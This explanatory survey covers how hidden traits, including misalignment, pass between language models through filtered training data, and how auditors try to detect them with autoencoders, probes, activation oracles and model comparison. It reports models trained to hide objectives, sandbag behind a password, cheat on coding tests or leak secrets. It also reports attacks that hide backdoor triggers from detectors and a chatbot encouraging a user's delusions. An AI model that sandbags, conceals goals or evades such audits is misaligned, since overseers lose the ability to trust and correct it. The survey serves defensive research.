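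Misalignment, a more serious trait, also passed to students through filtered data. Fine-tuning the larger GPT-4.1 on insecure computer code makes it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Cloud and colleagues had this misaligned teacher produce numbers, removed 34 with bad associations, such as 666, and trained a student on the rest. A judge model rated about 10 percent of the student's answers to neutral questions as misaligned, roughly ten times the rate for comparison students. They also trained a student on the teacher's solutions to school mathematics problems, keeping only correct solutions with no sign of misalignment. The judge rated about 8 percent of that student's answers as misaligned, against less than 1 percent for the comparison students.

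Judge models failed to detect the traits in the data reliably, and Cloud and colleagues saw no sign of them in the many examples they read themselves. Students with a different base model from the teacher's didn't reliably pick up the traits either. The one exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which probably share a starting point. So the numbers seem to contain patterns specific to one model rather than information that any reader could decode.

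### Faithful paraphrases from a biased teacher

Few developers train on lists of random numbers. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, tested ordinary prose and kept its meaning fixed. They started with 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals, such as "The software update greatly improved system performance." In a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation), they told the teacher model, GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved dolphins, thought about them all the time and should fill its answers with that love. They then told it to paraphrase each sentence faithfully and to treat its own views as irrelevant.

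Each sentence yielded 15 or 16 paraphrases. A judge model scored each one's faithfulness from 0 to 1, and Gisler and colleagues discarded any that scored 0.95 or less or contained a word related to the animal. A second judge from a newer model family rescored samples of the accepted paraphrases and rejected about 2 percent. The researchers fine-tuned a fresh GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the surviving pairs, then asked it 50 questions about its favourite animal, 200 times each. For comparison, they trained another student on paraphrases from a teacher with no system prompt.

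They repeated this with four other animals. For dolphins and eagles, they also had the teacher paraphrase insults to the animal it supposedly loved, such as "A dolphin's bloated appearance is aesthetically displeasing." The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often each student named the animal than the comparison student did.

| Teacher's animal | Unrelated sentences | Sentences hostile to the animal |
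|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 | +18.1 |
| Eagle | +11.1 | +12.8 |
| Owl | +3.6 (not significant) | not tested |
| Elephant | +2.6 | not tested |
| Wolf | +2.1 | not tested |

Ten thousand faithful paraphrases of insults to dolphins therefore made the student more likely to name the dolphin as its favourite. A student trained on the neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same insults showed no significant change, so the mention of dolphins alone doesn't explain the effect. The teacher also seems to have toned down very few of the insults. Gisler and colleagues read the dolphin paraphrases that the second judge had flagged and found that seven, or 0.3 percent of the accepted sample, softened or reversed the insult.

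The margins of error understate the uncertainty in these figures because they reflect variation between questions but not between training runs, and other experiments on subliminal learning vary a lot from run to run. No human checked the paraphrases systematically, so subtle differences in meaning may remain. The effect was large for only two of the five animals.

### How imitation can carry a trait

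Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that makes the effect less mysterious. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, sets out the mathematics in a compact form. Suppose teacher and student start with the same parameters, and a small change Δ to the teacher's parameters gives it a trait. On any input, the teacher's output then shifts by about *J*Δ, where *J* is the matrix of how much each output moves when each parameter moves. If the student takes a small training step to bring its output closer to the teacher's, its parameters move in the direction *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's own change is

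Δ · *J*ᵀ*J*Δ = ‖*J*Δ‖²

A squared length can't be negative, so imitating the teacher on any input moves the student partly in the direction that gave the teacher its trait, unless the teacher's change has no effect on its outputs for that input. A student with a different starting point has a different *J*, so the argument fails, which fits the finding about base models.

The theorem covers a single small step and gives the direction of the change but not its size. It also assumes that training changed the teacher's parameters, but the owl-loving teacher had the same parameters as the student and differed only in its system prompt. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for prompted teachers in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. A *steering vector* is a list of numbers that shifts a model's behaviour when researchers add it to the model's internal activity.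 Blank and colleagues found that telling a model it loves cats has much the same effect as adding a steering vector, and that training a student on the numbers the model generates gives the student a similar vector.

Their explanation is that the vector makes the model favour cats and, through quirks of that model's parameters, also makes some numbers slightly more likely. The student learns the vector because it helps to predict the numbers, so it also acquires the preference for cats. In another model, the vector for cats would affect different numbers. When Blank and colleagues removed the vector from the teacher as it wrote the numbers, the student acquired almost none of the trait. Undoing the corresponding change in a trained student removed just over half of the trait, so a single vector may not fully explain the trait in the student.

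This also helps explain why preferences for some animals don't transfer. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the vector to an untrained model never made it name the animal, and students of teachers that "loved" these animals didn't acquire the preference either.

### Only with a cheap method of fine-tuning

The strongest reason for caution about subliminal learning is that it may depend on *LoRA*, a way to fine-tune a model cheaply. A model keeps most of its parameters in large matrices. Full fine-tuning adjusts every entry. LoRA leaves the original matrix *W*₀ as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices, which together form an *adapter*:

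*W* = *W*₀ + (*α*/*r*)*BA*

Here *α* sets the strength of the adapter and *r* is its *rank*, the number of columns in *B* and of rows in *A*. If *W*₀ is a 4,000 × 4,000 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while LoRA with a rank of 8 adjusts 64,000.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the number experiment on the open model Qwen2.5-7B with adapters of many ranks. The transfer was weak at low ranks, peaked at middle ranks, faded at high ones and disappeared with full fine-tuning. The best rank also depended on the trait (8 for cats, 64 for eagles), so failing to find the effect at one rank doesn't rule it out at another.

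They also changed the system prompt between training and testing. The table shows how often, in percent, a wolf-loving teacher's students named the wolf after training with Qwen's default system prompt. The untrained model named it 8.9 percent of the time.

| System prompt in the test | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default, as in training | 1.0 | 20.8 | 50.4 | 46.3 | 22.0 |
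| None | 11.4 | 12.9 | 12.9 | 12.8 | 10.7 |
| The same text, but naming ChatGPT and OpenAI | 16.8 | 18.8 | 19.9 | 19.5 | 15.5 |

The last two rows hardly change with rank, so they probably show mostly how often the model picks wolves under those prompts anyway. Nief and colleagues then switched the adapter on only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, which preserved most of the effect for cats and eagles. Switching it on everywhere except at that word removed most of the effect. Training had evidently tied the student's preference to text that appeared in every training example.

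Blank and colleagues also found subliminal learning only with LoRA, so two teams agree about these open models. But the title of Nief and colleagues' paper claims more than that. The theorem doesn't depend on LoRA, and Cloud and colleagues observed the effect in a digit-classifying network small enough to train without it. The effect also appears more consistently with OpenAI's fine-tuning service than with open models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose the service's method. Gisler and colleagues got their strongest result on that service, with dolphins, while Nief and colleagues found no effect for dolphins on Qwen at any LoRA rank.

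Nobody has fully explained why correcting a student's guesses about digits changes which animal it favors, when it could instead learn which digits are common. One plausible answer is that a narrow adapter has too little capacity to learn the digits directly, so shifting along a direction the model already has is the easiest way to fit them. That would explain why the effect fades at high ranks, but not why cats and eagles need different ranks.

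### Removing the harmful steps

Some traits also pass between models from different companies, which the theorem can't explain. Andrew Draganov and colleagues had a biased teacher model write short answers to ordinary questions, then filtered out every mention of its bias. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (Jürß and Liò, 2026) reports that the bias still transferred between model families, and that no filter Draganov's team tried removed it reliably, even when the filter's instructions named the bias. Prose answers can carry more associations that any model could learn than numbers can, so this *phantom transfer* may work differently from subliminal learning.

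In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, Dixit (2026) tested a filter on training data for AI agents. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the first version of the data, about 1,000 records of an agent at work, including harmful actions such as shutting down another agent's process. For the second version, Gemini deleted the harmful actions and left the other steps in place. For the third, it wrote harmless records from the start. Dixit fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, on each version and measured how often each resulting model leaked confidential information in a simulated workplace.

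| Training data | Leaked information |
|---|---|
| None | 4.6% |
| A public set of tool-use examples | 7.3% |
| Records harmless from the start | 15.5% |
| Records with harmful actions | 24.9% |
| The same records, harmful actions deleted | 24.6% |

Deleting the harmful actions made no measurable difference, even though it left nothing harmful for a filter to catch. Dixit suspects that the remaining steps still carry the teacher's disposition, either in the tool and argument names or in the order of the steps, but didn't test which. The leak test used a single scenario, so the rates might be quite different in another. Even the harmless records tripled the leak rate, and when Claude 3.7 Sonnet rather than Gemini wrote them, the rate was 11.0 percent.

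Adding a judge model after a keyword filter does not reduce transfer when the filter has left little for the judge to find. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), the judge caught all five destructive test cases but removed only one of 1,200 records that had already passed a keyword filter. Average transfer over three training runs was 41.8 percent with the judge and 35.5 percent without it. In one run, removing that single record raised transfer from 8.8 to 27.8 percent, which gives an idea of how noisy these experiments are.

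### Facts scattered across documents

Developers also filter data to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, for example by deleting documents that explain how to make a pathogen. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested whether a model could recover a missing fact from indirect evidence. The researchers gave Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos code names such as City 50337. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on 25,225 examples, each giving the distance or compass direction between a coded city and a known one. They used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that no single example would come close to identifying the coded city.

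The researchers then asked the model which city City 50337 was, without putting any of the examples in its prompt or letting it reason in writing before it answered. It gave the right name 56 percent of the time, averaged over the coded cities and ten training runs. It could also use what it had inferred. When it had to pick the city's typical food from a list that included dishes from neighbouring countries, it gave the right one a probability of 57 percent.

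Each example narrows the answer down a little. A distance of 16,900 kilometres from Sydney puts the city somewhere on a circle, a second distance usually leaves two points, and a third determines which is correct. Each example provides less evidence in other tasks, such as one where the model saw single flips of a biased coin. A coin that lands heads 80 percent of the time is only 1.14 times as likely to land heads on a given flip as one that does so 70 percent of the time, so telling them apart with 90 percent confidence takes at least 122 flips. The trained models were poor at stating the bias, but the probabilities given by 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models were enough to identify the coin.

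The coin's bias is an accumulating property, but another task involved an interaction property. The model had to work out the values of hidden bits from examples that each showed only whether the sum of several bits was odd or even. Suppose *X*₁ + *X*₂ and *X*₁ + *X*₂ + *X*₃ are both odd. If the bits are fair coin flips, we learn nothing about any single bit from either fact alone, but the two together imply that *X*₃ is 0. A filter that scored each example by how much it revealed about *X*₃ would give both a score of zero. GPT-3.5 gave the correct values an average probability of 80 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

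The models struggled with harder problems, such as stating more complicated arithmetic functions from examples of inputs and outputs. When the examples came from an unlabelled mixture of two functions, the models identified the pair more often than chance but still did poorly. The researchers concluded that models of the time were unlikely to piece together dangerous knowledge this way. However, GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both attempted.

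Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) found a sharper limit in *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning*. They trained open models on facts about invented people, such as one person's birth year and the fact that someone else was born in the same year. When asked for the second person's birth year, the main model was right 5 percent of the time, the same rate as guessing among 20 years. It was right every time when both facts were in its prompt. Putting the two facts next to each other in the training data hardly helped.

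These results are compatible. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes the ability shown in *Connecting the Dots* as finding a common pattern in many observations, and there were about 5,000 observations of each city. Hu and colleagues' questions had no such pattern, since each answer depended on two particular facts. Dangerous recipes probably resemble the birth years more than the cities. This offers limited reassurance now, because current models are far more capable and often reason in writing before they answer. Once a model has written down the separate facts, they are in its context, and even the models Hu and colleagues tested could easily combine facts there.

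### Checks on the whole dataset

Jürß and Liò found that phantom transfer leaves a trace in the dataset as a whole. They turned each answer into a list of numbers, using a program that gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. From each list they subtracted the list for an unbiased model's answer to the same question, and then averaged the differences over the dataset. They then looked up which words in a large vocabulary had lists closest to the average. For a dataset with a hidden bias towards Catholicism, these words included "spirituality" and "religion".

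This works because the bias accumulates. Averaging 10,000 independent answers shrinks random variation a hundredfold but leaves a consistent bias unchanged.

When Jürß and Liò could compare the answers with those of an unbiased copy of the teacher, the 20 closest words included one related to the bias for 97 percent of datasets, and the method wrongly pointed to a given other bias in 7 percent of cases. The resulting score was 0.83, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the teacher was unknown and other models served as the reference, the rates were 57 and 11 percent and the score was 0.46. At those rates, if one dataset in 100 had a particular bias, only about 5 percent of alarms would be correct. The method also finds a topic without showing whether the data favours or opposes it. Every test dataset came entirely from a biased teacher, and a dataset with a few biased answers mixed in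 would be harder to catch.

Number sequences have no meaning for such a program to measure. Blank and colleagues' work suggests another approach. They found that adding a trait's vector to a model usually made it slightly better at predicting numbers that the same model had written under the influence of that trait. An overseer could add up this improvement over a whole dataset, but would need the teacher's base model and a list of suspected traits. Blank and colleagues used the measurement to explain subliminal learning, not to detect it.

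### Testing the student, the teacher and the source

Developers can also let the training happen and examine the result. This is simplest for facts, since a developer who has deleted a fact knows what to ask about. Hidden traits are harder to test for, and the student may not acquire the same trait as the teacher. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, trained students under 30 combinations of model, data and type of trait, with 30 teachers in each. In 75 percent of the 900 cases, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own, measured by the change in the logarithm of its probability. For example, a teacher that preferred vermilion produced a student with a much stronger preference for red and almost no change for vermilion, so a test for vermilion alone would have missed the shift toward red.

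The test also has to resemble the training. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, a student trained with a system prompt that named ChatGPT chose the wolf 98 percent of the time under that prompt and less than 1 percent under Qwen's. General safety tests can also be uninformative. Dixit's students all got similarly worse on standard benchmarks, whether or not their training data came from records with harmful actions, and differed only on the specific test for leaks.

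If testers don't know what to look for, they can ask the student model about itself. According to *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), earlier work found that models fine-tuned on insecure code could report that the code they write is insecure. Testers can't rely on such reports if a model behaves well only when it is being evaluated.

Madl's results suggest that the right check depends on how the trait is transmitted. In the small image network, comparing the student's first training step with the change in the teacher predicted the amount of transfer almost perfectly, before the student had trained at all. The same comparison was unreliable in language models. When Madl hid single words, such as a company's name, from a language model student's training, the student's probability for the hidden word still rose to 0.40 on average, about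 2,500 times its starting value. Comparing the finished student's word probabilities with those of its base model reveals this increase. But when the trait was *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, the student acquired about 63 percent of the teacher's effect, and four different audits failed to detect it.

For traits of that kind, Madl recommends controlling where the data comes from. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording the source of training data and testing the teacher directly, which is easier than searching its output for traces. The record has to include the teacher's instructions as well as its name. GPT-4.1 nano already names the dolphin about 32 percent of the time, but its increased preference for dolphins came from the system prompt, and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote harmful records because Dixit prompted it to. Testing either model without its instructions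 would have missed these effects. Choosing a teacher with a different base model from the student's should prevent most subliminal learning, but it didn't prevent phantom transfer or the leaks in Dixit's experiment.

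## Inside the model: what a list of features leaves out

A trait that leaves no readable sign in a model's training data or answers may still show in its internal activity. Each layer of a language model computes a list of thousands of numbers, called an *activation*, for every token (a word or piece of a word) the model processes. These numbers rarely mean anything on their own, so interpretability researchers look for *features*, directions in the activation that each seem to stand for one concept, and read those one at a time. An overseer with a good list of features could check whether the one for deception is active.

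Reading a model's features one at a time is element-wise oversight of its internals, and it has helped some auditors find hidden faults. But an activation can carry a concept that no single feature shows, and simple methods that read the whole activation have often done better.

### How researchers make and label features

The standard tool is a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rewrites each activation as a mixture of a few features from a large dictionary. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, for example, used a dictionary of 65,536 features for activations of 4,096 numbers, with about 128 features active at a time. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, give the usual form. An encoder computes the strength of every feature, *f*, from the activation *x*. A decoder then turns the strengths back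 into an approximate activation, *x̂*:

*f* = ReLU(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁)

*x̂* = *W*₂*f* + *b*₂

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and each column of *W*₂ is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts the matrices *W* and the constants *b* to minimize

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* · sparsity(*f*)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one. The second, the sparsity term, grows with the number of active features or with their total strength, and *λ* sets its weight. Neither term measures whether a feature makes sense to a person. Researchers rely on the sparsity term to produce features that do, on the theory that a short description of an activation will use the same concepts as the model.

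The next step is to work out what each feature means. Dictionaries typically hold between 16,384 and 262,144 features, too many for people to read, so language models do most of the labeling. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the process, which handles one feature at a time. A program collects snippets of text that activate the feature, and a language model writes a short label for what they have in common. If the snippets contain "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", the label might be "mathematics". A second model tests the label by using it to tell snippets that activate the feature from snippets that don't.

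### Splits, gaps and overlaps

The pressure to use few features can split one concept into many. Martin-Linares and Ling give the example of punctuation, which may end up with separate features for commas, full stops and question marks, but none for punctuation in general. That split follows a real distinction, but Kim and colleagues also describe *incoherent splitting*, where two features each respond to an arbitrary subset of mathematical terms. Each feature looks fine on its own, and the fault shows only when the two are compared. A dictionary of 16,384 features contains 134 million pairs, so Kim and colleagues have reviewers compare only features with similar directions.

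*Absorption* is harder to spot. A feature seems to track a concept but has hidden exceptions, because a more specific feature has taken over some of its cases. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for numbers and one for dates, and their directions are at right angles. A date activates both at strength 1, so if the sparsity term adds up the strengths, the penalty is 2*λ*. If training turns the date feature until it points halfway between the two original directions, it can rebuild the same activation alone at a strength of √2, and the penalty falls to about 1.41*λ*. The number feature then no longer activates on dates, but its label is still "numbers", because every snippet that activates it contains a number and the snippets don't show which numbers are missing.

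Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often features have gaps like this. For each feature in a sample from a dictionary of about a million, they took snippets that activated it, had a language model write ten similar ones, and counted how many also activated it. Of 1,347 features that scored well on interpretability, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new snippets, and 23 to a fifth or fewer. Poorly written snippets don't explain the failures, because people judging blind rated 79 percent of the failed snippets as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83 percent of real examples.

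Roughly 94 percent of these features worked more often than not, which is better than the theory of absorption might suggest. But Tian and colleagues had first removed rare features and those that stopped responding when they shortened the text. This left 2,061 of the 10,000 features they had sampled, probably the simpler ones.

A label can also be accurate and still fail to identify the feature. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 features that experts had labelled by hand and found only 235 different labels. "Plural nouns" covered 101 features, and 82.1 percent of features shared a label with at least one other. The usual test can't detect this because it measures whether the label predicts when a feature is active, and "plural nouns" may predict this equally well for all 101. The experts' notes show that the features differ.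 For instance, some respond to plurals in algebra and others to plurals in scientific writing. The sample probably exaggerates the problem, since it spans many layers of two models and concentrates on a few grammatical concepts.

Larger dictionaries rebuild activations more accurately, but they don't fix these faults. Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity falls as dictionaries grow, and Martin-Linares and Ling describe how the extra room lets training split concepts further. This raises the question of whether features are the basic units of a model's computation, which Leask and colleagues (2025) tested. According to Martin-Linares and Ling, Leask and colleagues found that many features are approximately mixtures of a smaller set of more basic ones. McCann reports that Leask and colleagues also found that nominally identical training procedures produce different sets of features.

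Nobody has a correct list of a real model's features to compare a dictionary against. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore built artificial data from features they had chosen themselves. Sparse autoencoders recovered 9 percent of those features.

Even a complete dictionary would leave out how features affect one another. Since it holds more features than the activation has numbers, their directions can't all be at right angles, and the reading for one feature picks up some activity from others. If twenty active features of strength 1 each overlap a silent one by 0.1, they add 2 to its reading unless the encoder corrects for them. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, define the interference between two features as

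*I* = *ρπM*

where *ρ* is the overlap of their directions, *π* is how often both are active, and *M* is the average product of their strengths when they are. Two features that overlap by 0.1, with both active on 20 percent of tokens and an average product of 5, have an interference of 0.1. So do two features that overlap by 0.5 but are both active on only 0.2 percent of tokens, with an average product of 100. Features that overlap heavily but are never active together don't interfere at all. Interference isn't always harmful, and an encoder can offset it with the constants *b*. But it depends on the pair, so an overseer can't read it off the labels of single features.

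### Twenty weak signals and one probe

Suppose a concept, such as an intention to deceive, raises the activity of each of twenty features by 0.8 standard deviations, and each feature's ordinary fluctuations follow a bell curve. An overseer flags a text if any of these features rises more than 3 standard deviations above its usual level. She flags 2.7 percent of texts when the concept is absent and only 24 percent when it is present.

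Suppose she adds up the twenty readings instead. If they fluctuate independently, their sum has a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5. The concept raises the sum by 16, which is 3.6 standard deviations. With a threshold that keeps the false alarm rate at 2.7 percent, she catches the concept in 95 percent of the texts that contain it.

A *linear probe* can do this without a dictionary. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Researchers find the weights by training the probe on activations from texts with and without the concept. Because features are directions in the activation, suitable weights can add up all twenty signals even if nobody knows those features exist.

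The gain depends on the readings being independent, as it does when an overseer adds up clues from many outputs. If each pair of the twenty readings had a correlation of 0.2, the probe would catch only 38 percent at the same rate of false alarms. A probe is also a weighted sum, so it suits accumulating properties. It can't detect that exactly one of two features is active unless an earlier layer of the model has computed this and represented the answer as a separate direction.

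In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared the two approaches at detecting users who ask a model for something harmful. They used activations from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and trained on about 4,000 prompts. The 3,850 test prompts came from other sources and included new *jailbreaks*, wordings meant to get around a model's safety training. Some prompts only looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the key words in a dangerous question.

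The linear probe scored above 0.999 on these new prompts. The score is the probability that the probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 1 is perfect. A probe that used the best single feature couldn't even fit its training examples. Probes that used about twenty features fitted them, but scored distinctly lower than the linear probe on the new prompts. Adapting the autoencoder to chat data closed only about half the gap.

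Smith and colleagues expected the reverse, because a few meaningful features should not reflect accidental patterns in the training data. They aren't sure why it didn't happen. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the autoencoder may have learned the right concepts badly. Another test suggests that aggregation was only part of the problem. They trained an ordinary linear probe on the rebuilt activation *x̂*, which combines the activity of all the features. On the new prompts, this probe scored 0.048 lower than the probe on the real activation. The autoencoder had evidently discarded some useful information that no better way of adding up its features could recover.

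Features did help with checking the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, which worked only because the harmless set contained questions and the harmful set did not. Smith and colleagues removed such differences before the comparison, which also helped the linear probe. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* shows that simpler methods can find similar faults in datasets. In its tests, probes built on features occasionally performed best on single datasets, but adding them to a set of other methods did not consistently improve results.

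Some of the weakness may come from training autoencoders on one token at a time. Wang and colleagues trained one on the average activation of whole passages, from 32 to 512 tokens long, and tested whether its features could detect *backtracking*, where a model abandons one line of reasoning and tries another. The word "wait" is a common cue, but "Please wait by the entrance" isn't backtracking. After the researchers removed the cue words, passage features still found 66 percent of cases, while token features found less than 5 percent. Reading whole passages therefore helps, much as Minsky and Papert's machine could decide more properties when each test covered more of the picture.

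### What features contribute to an audit

Sparse autoencoders are attractive for auditing models with unknown faults because, unlike linear probes, they don't need labelled examples of what to look for. In 2025, Anthropic tried them on a model that its researchers had trained to pursue a hidden objective, and some of the auditing teams used features to help find the objective.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers made one such model. They first trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases of *reward models* (the models that score answers during training). For example, reward models supposedly give higher scores to recipes that include chocolate and lower scores to answers that advise seeing a doctor. The researchers then trained the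 model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe later experiments in which other researchers used AI agents as the auditors. The agents succeeded with an autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, including the documents about the study, but failed with one trained without those documents. The features may therefore have worked partly as a way to search the training data for incriminating text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own autoencoder on general text, and it didn't reliably help. The auditors found features for individual biases, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but none for their shared root cause, the idea that the model was exploiting known errors in reward models.

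Researchers try to study such connections with *attribution graphs*. For a single prompt, they draw the active features as points and link each one to the later features and output words it influences. When Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude Haiku 3.5 completes a rhyming couplet, they found that features for possible rhymes, such as "rabbit", were already active at the end of a first line finishing in "grab it". Such a graph can show an interaction that a list of features would miss. But its points are features from a dictionary, so it will also miss any concept the dictionary lacks.

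*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes another audit, in which the auditors examined features only after they had lost the game. A red team trained five models, two of which deliberately performed badly on tests unless the prompt contained a password, and a blue team had to find those two. In the first phase, the blue team read transcripts, tried different prompts and used linear probes. It classified one model correctly, missed one that was underperforming, and wrongly flagged all three normal models. The probes correctly flagged one of the two underperforming models, but they also raised false alarms because the red team had given the models harmless quirks, such as a fondness for double negatives.

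Once the answers were known, the researchers looked at features. One, labelled "The assistant acknowledging potential for incorrect information", was more active when a guilty model took the tests without the password than with it. But the difference appeared only after they adjusted the readings to match on ordinary chats. Taylor and colleagues think the blue team might have counted this as evidence of underperformance, but they found no strong sign that features would have let it win the game.

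Training was the most effective approach. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both guilty models on that test. It sometimes improved innocent models too, so even with this method the blue team classified only two of the five models correctly.

### Putting a whole activation into words

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' *natural language autoencoder* replaces the list of features with a paragraph. One language model writes a description of an activation, and a second reconstructs the activation from that description alone. Researchers train both to make the reconstruction as close as possible to the original, and the versions they tested recovered 60 to 80 percent of the variation. A description can express a relation between concepts that a feature dictionary may have no entry for.

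In the audit of the model with 47 biases, agents given these descriptions found the root cause without access to the training data. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read descriptions that connected this with known biases of reward models. The descriptions mainly helped agents connect an oddity they had already noticed with its cause, and didn't significantly increase the number of separate biases the agents found. The choice of layer also mattered, since descriptions from a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the root cause.

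Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the method to check whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspected that it was being tested. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned a test. They flagged more than 5 percent of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven where the model never wrote that it suspected anything. For comparison, they flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations. But in a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the method detected less suspicion than the model had openly expressed, apparently because few of the sampled tokens came from the relevant passage.

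The descriptions often contain false details. One description of a text on Korean history named a source that the text didn't mention. Broad themes are more reliable, especially when they recur across neighbouring tokens. To test whether a description reflects something the model uses, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description of Opus 4.6's plan for the rhyming couplet. They turned both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then changed its rhyme about half the time.

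An *activation oracle* is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles on about a million examples, such as questions about a hidden system prompt or about the words before and after an activation. They then tested the oracles on models with secrets that the oracles had never seen.

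| Secret | Activation oracle | Best earlier method using internal activity |
|---|---|---|
| A word the model hints at but never says | 21% | 4% |
| An encoded instruction the model follows but doesn't reveal | 59% | 52% |

The oracle received the activations from an entire prompt and one direct question, while the earlier methods needed a separate procedure for each task. Even so, it failed to name the secret word about four times out of five.

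An oracle's answers are also hard to check. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists invented facts and vague answers among the problems, and warns that an oracle can appear to read a model's thoughts when it has only reconstructed the surrounding text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could shift an oracle's scores by 10 percent. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that the confidence oracles write down barely predicts whether they are right.

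Results on deliberately altered models may not carry over to faults that arise by accident. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found that how easily researchers can read a planted behaviour depends strongly on how the model was trained. Karvonen and colleagues tried to allow for this by mixing ordinary conversations into the training data of several test models, since training only on the planted behaviour can leave unusually obvious traces.

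### Comparing a suspect model with a clean one

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, look for faults without naming any concept. They fine-tune a trusted public model to copy the activations of a suspect model on around 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are unlikely to trigger a rare hidden behaviour, so the copy learns the suspect model's ordinary behaviour but not the hidden one. They then give both models 518 groups of ten new prompts and rank the groups by how much the models' activations differ.

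In one test, the suspect model quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average group, and prompts that expressed an obsession with another fictional series scored 2.7 above it. An auditor could guess the trigger from these related prompts without using it.

Another suspect model gave slanted political answers only when the user claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. This is an interaction property because neither condition triggers the behaviour alone. Prompts that met both conditions scored 7.0 standard deviations above ordinary ones, while near misses scored 3.7. The comparison can detect the combination because it measures what the model does with the whole prompt.

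The table shows how well the method put the relevant groups at the top of the ranking, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

| Hidden behaviour | Score | Score for a random order |
|---|---|---|
| Planted triggers (eight models) | 0.40 to 0.85 | 0.16 to 0.31 |
| Deliberate underperformance | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| Cheating on coding tests | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Political censorship in Qwen2.5 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Political censorship in DeepSeek | 0.22 | 0.16 |

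The perfect score for cheating is weaker evidence than it looks. Only one of the 518 groups was relevant, and almost all of that model's extra training was on graded tasks, so its activations might have differed there even if it had never learned to cheat. All the models were also small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

An auditor can't tell from a ranking whether the model has a fault, because some group comes first even when there is nothing to find. Differences can also have innocent causes. For example, two models from different developers may handle sensitive requests differently, and those prompts will rank high even though nobody has tampered with either model.

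Haselhorst and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the method and trains the suspect to keep its activations close to the trusted model's. This cut the Harry Potter trigger's success rate from 100 percent to between 13 and 48 percent. They take this as a sign that hiding the behaviour means losing most of it. But in the setting where the trigger still worked 48 percent of the time, the Harry Potter group dropped from first place to 31st, so an auditor who read only the top ten would have missed it.

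The method also depends on the behaviour being rare. If a model flatters every user, ordinary prompts will bring out the flattery too, and the trusted model will learn to copy it.

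## Long conversations: harm that builds up over many replies

In May 2025, ChatGPT convinced a user named Allan Brooks that the fate of the world depended on him. Over nearly a month, it also led him to believe that he had found critical weaknesses in the internet and that signals from his future self showed he couldn't die. It encouraged him to build a tractor beam and urged him to warn the US National Security Agency. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, analysed the transcripts, which contain more than a million words, in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025).

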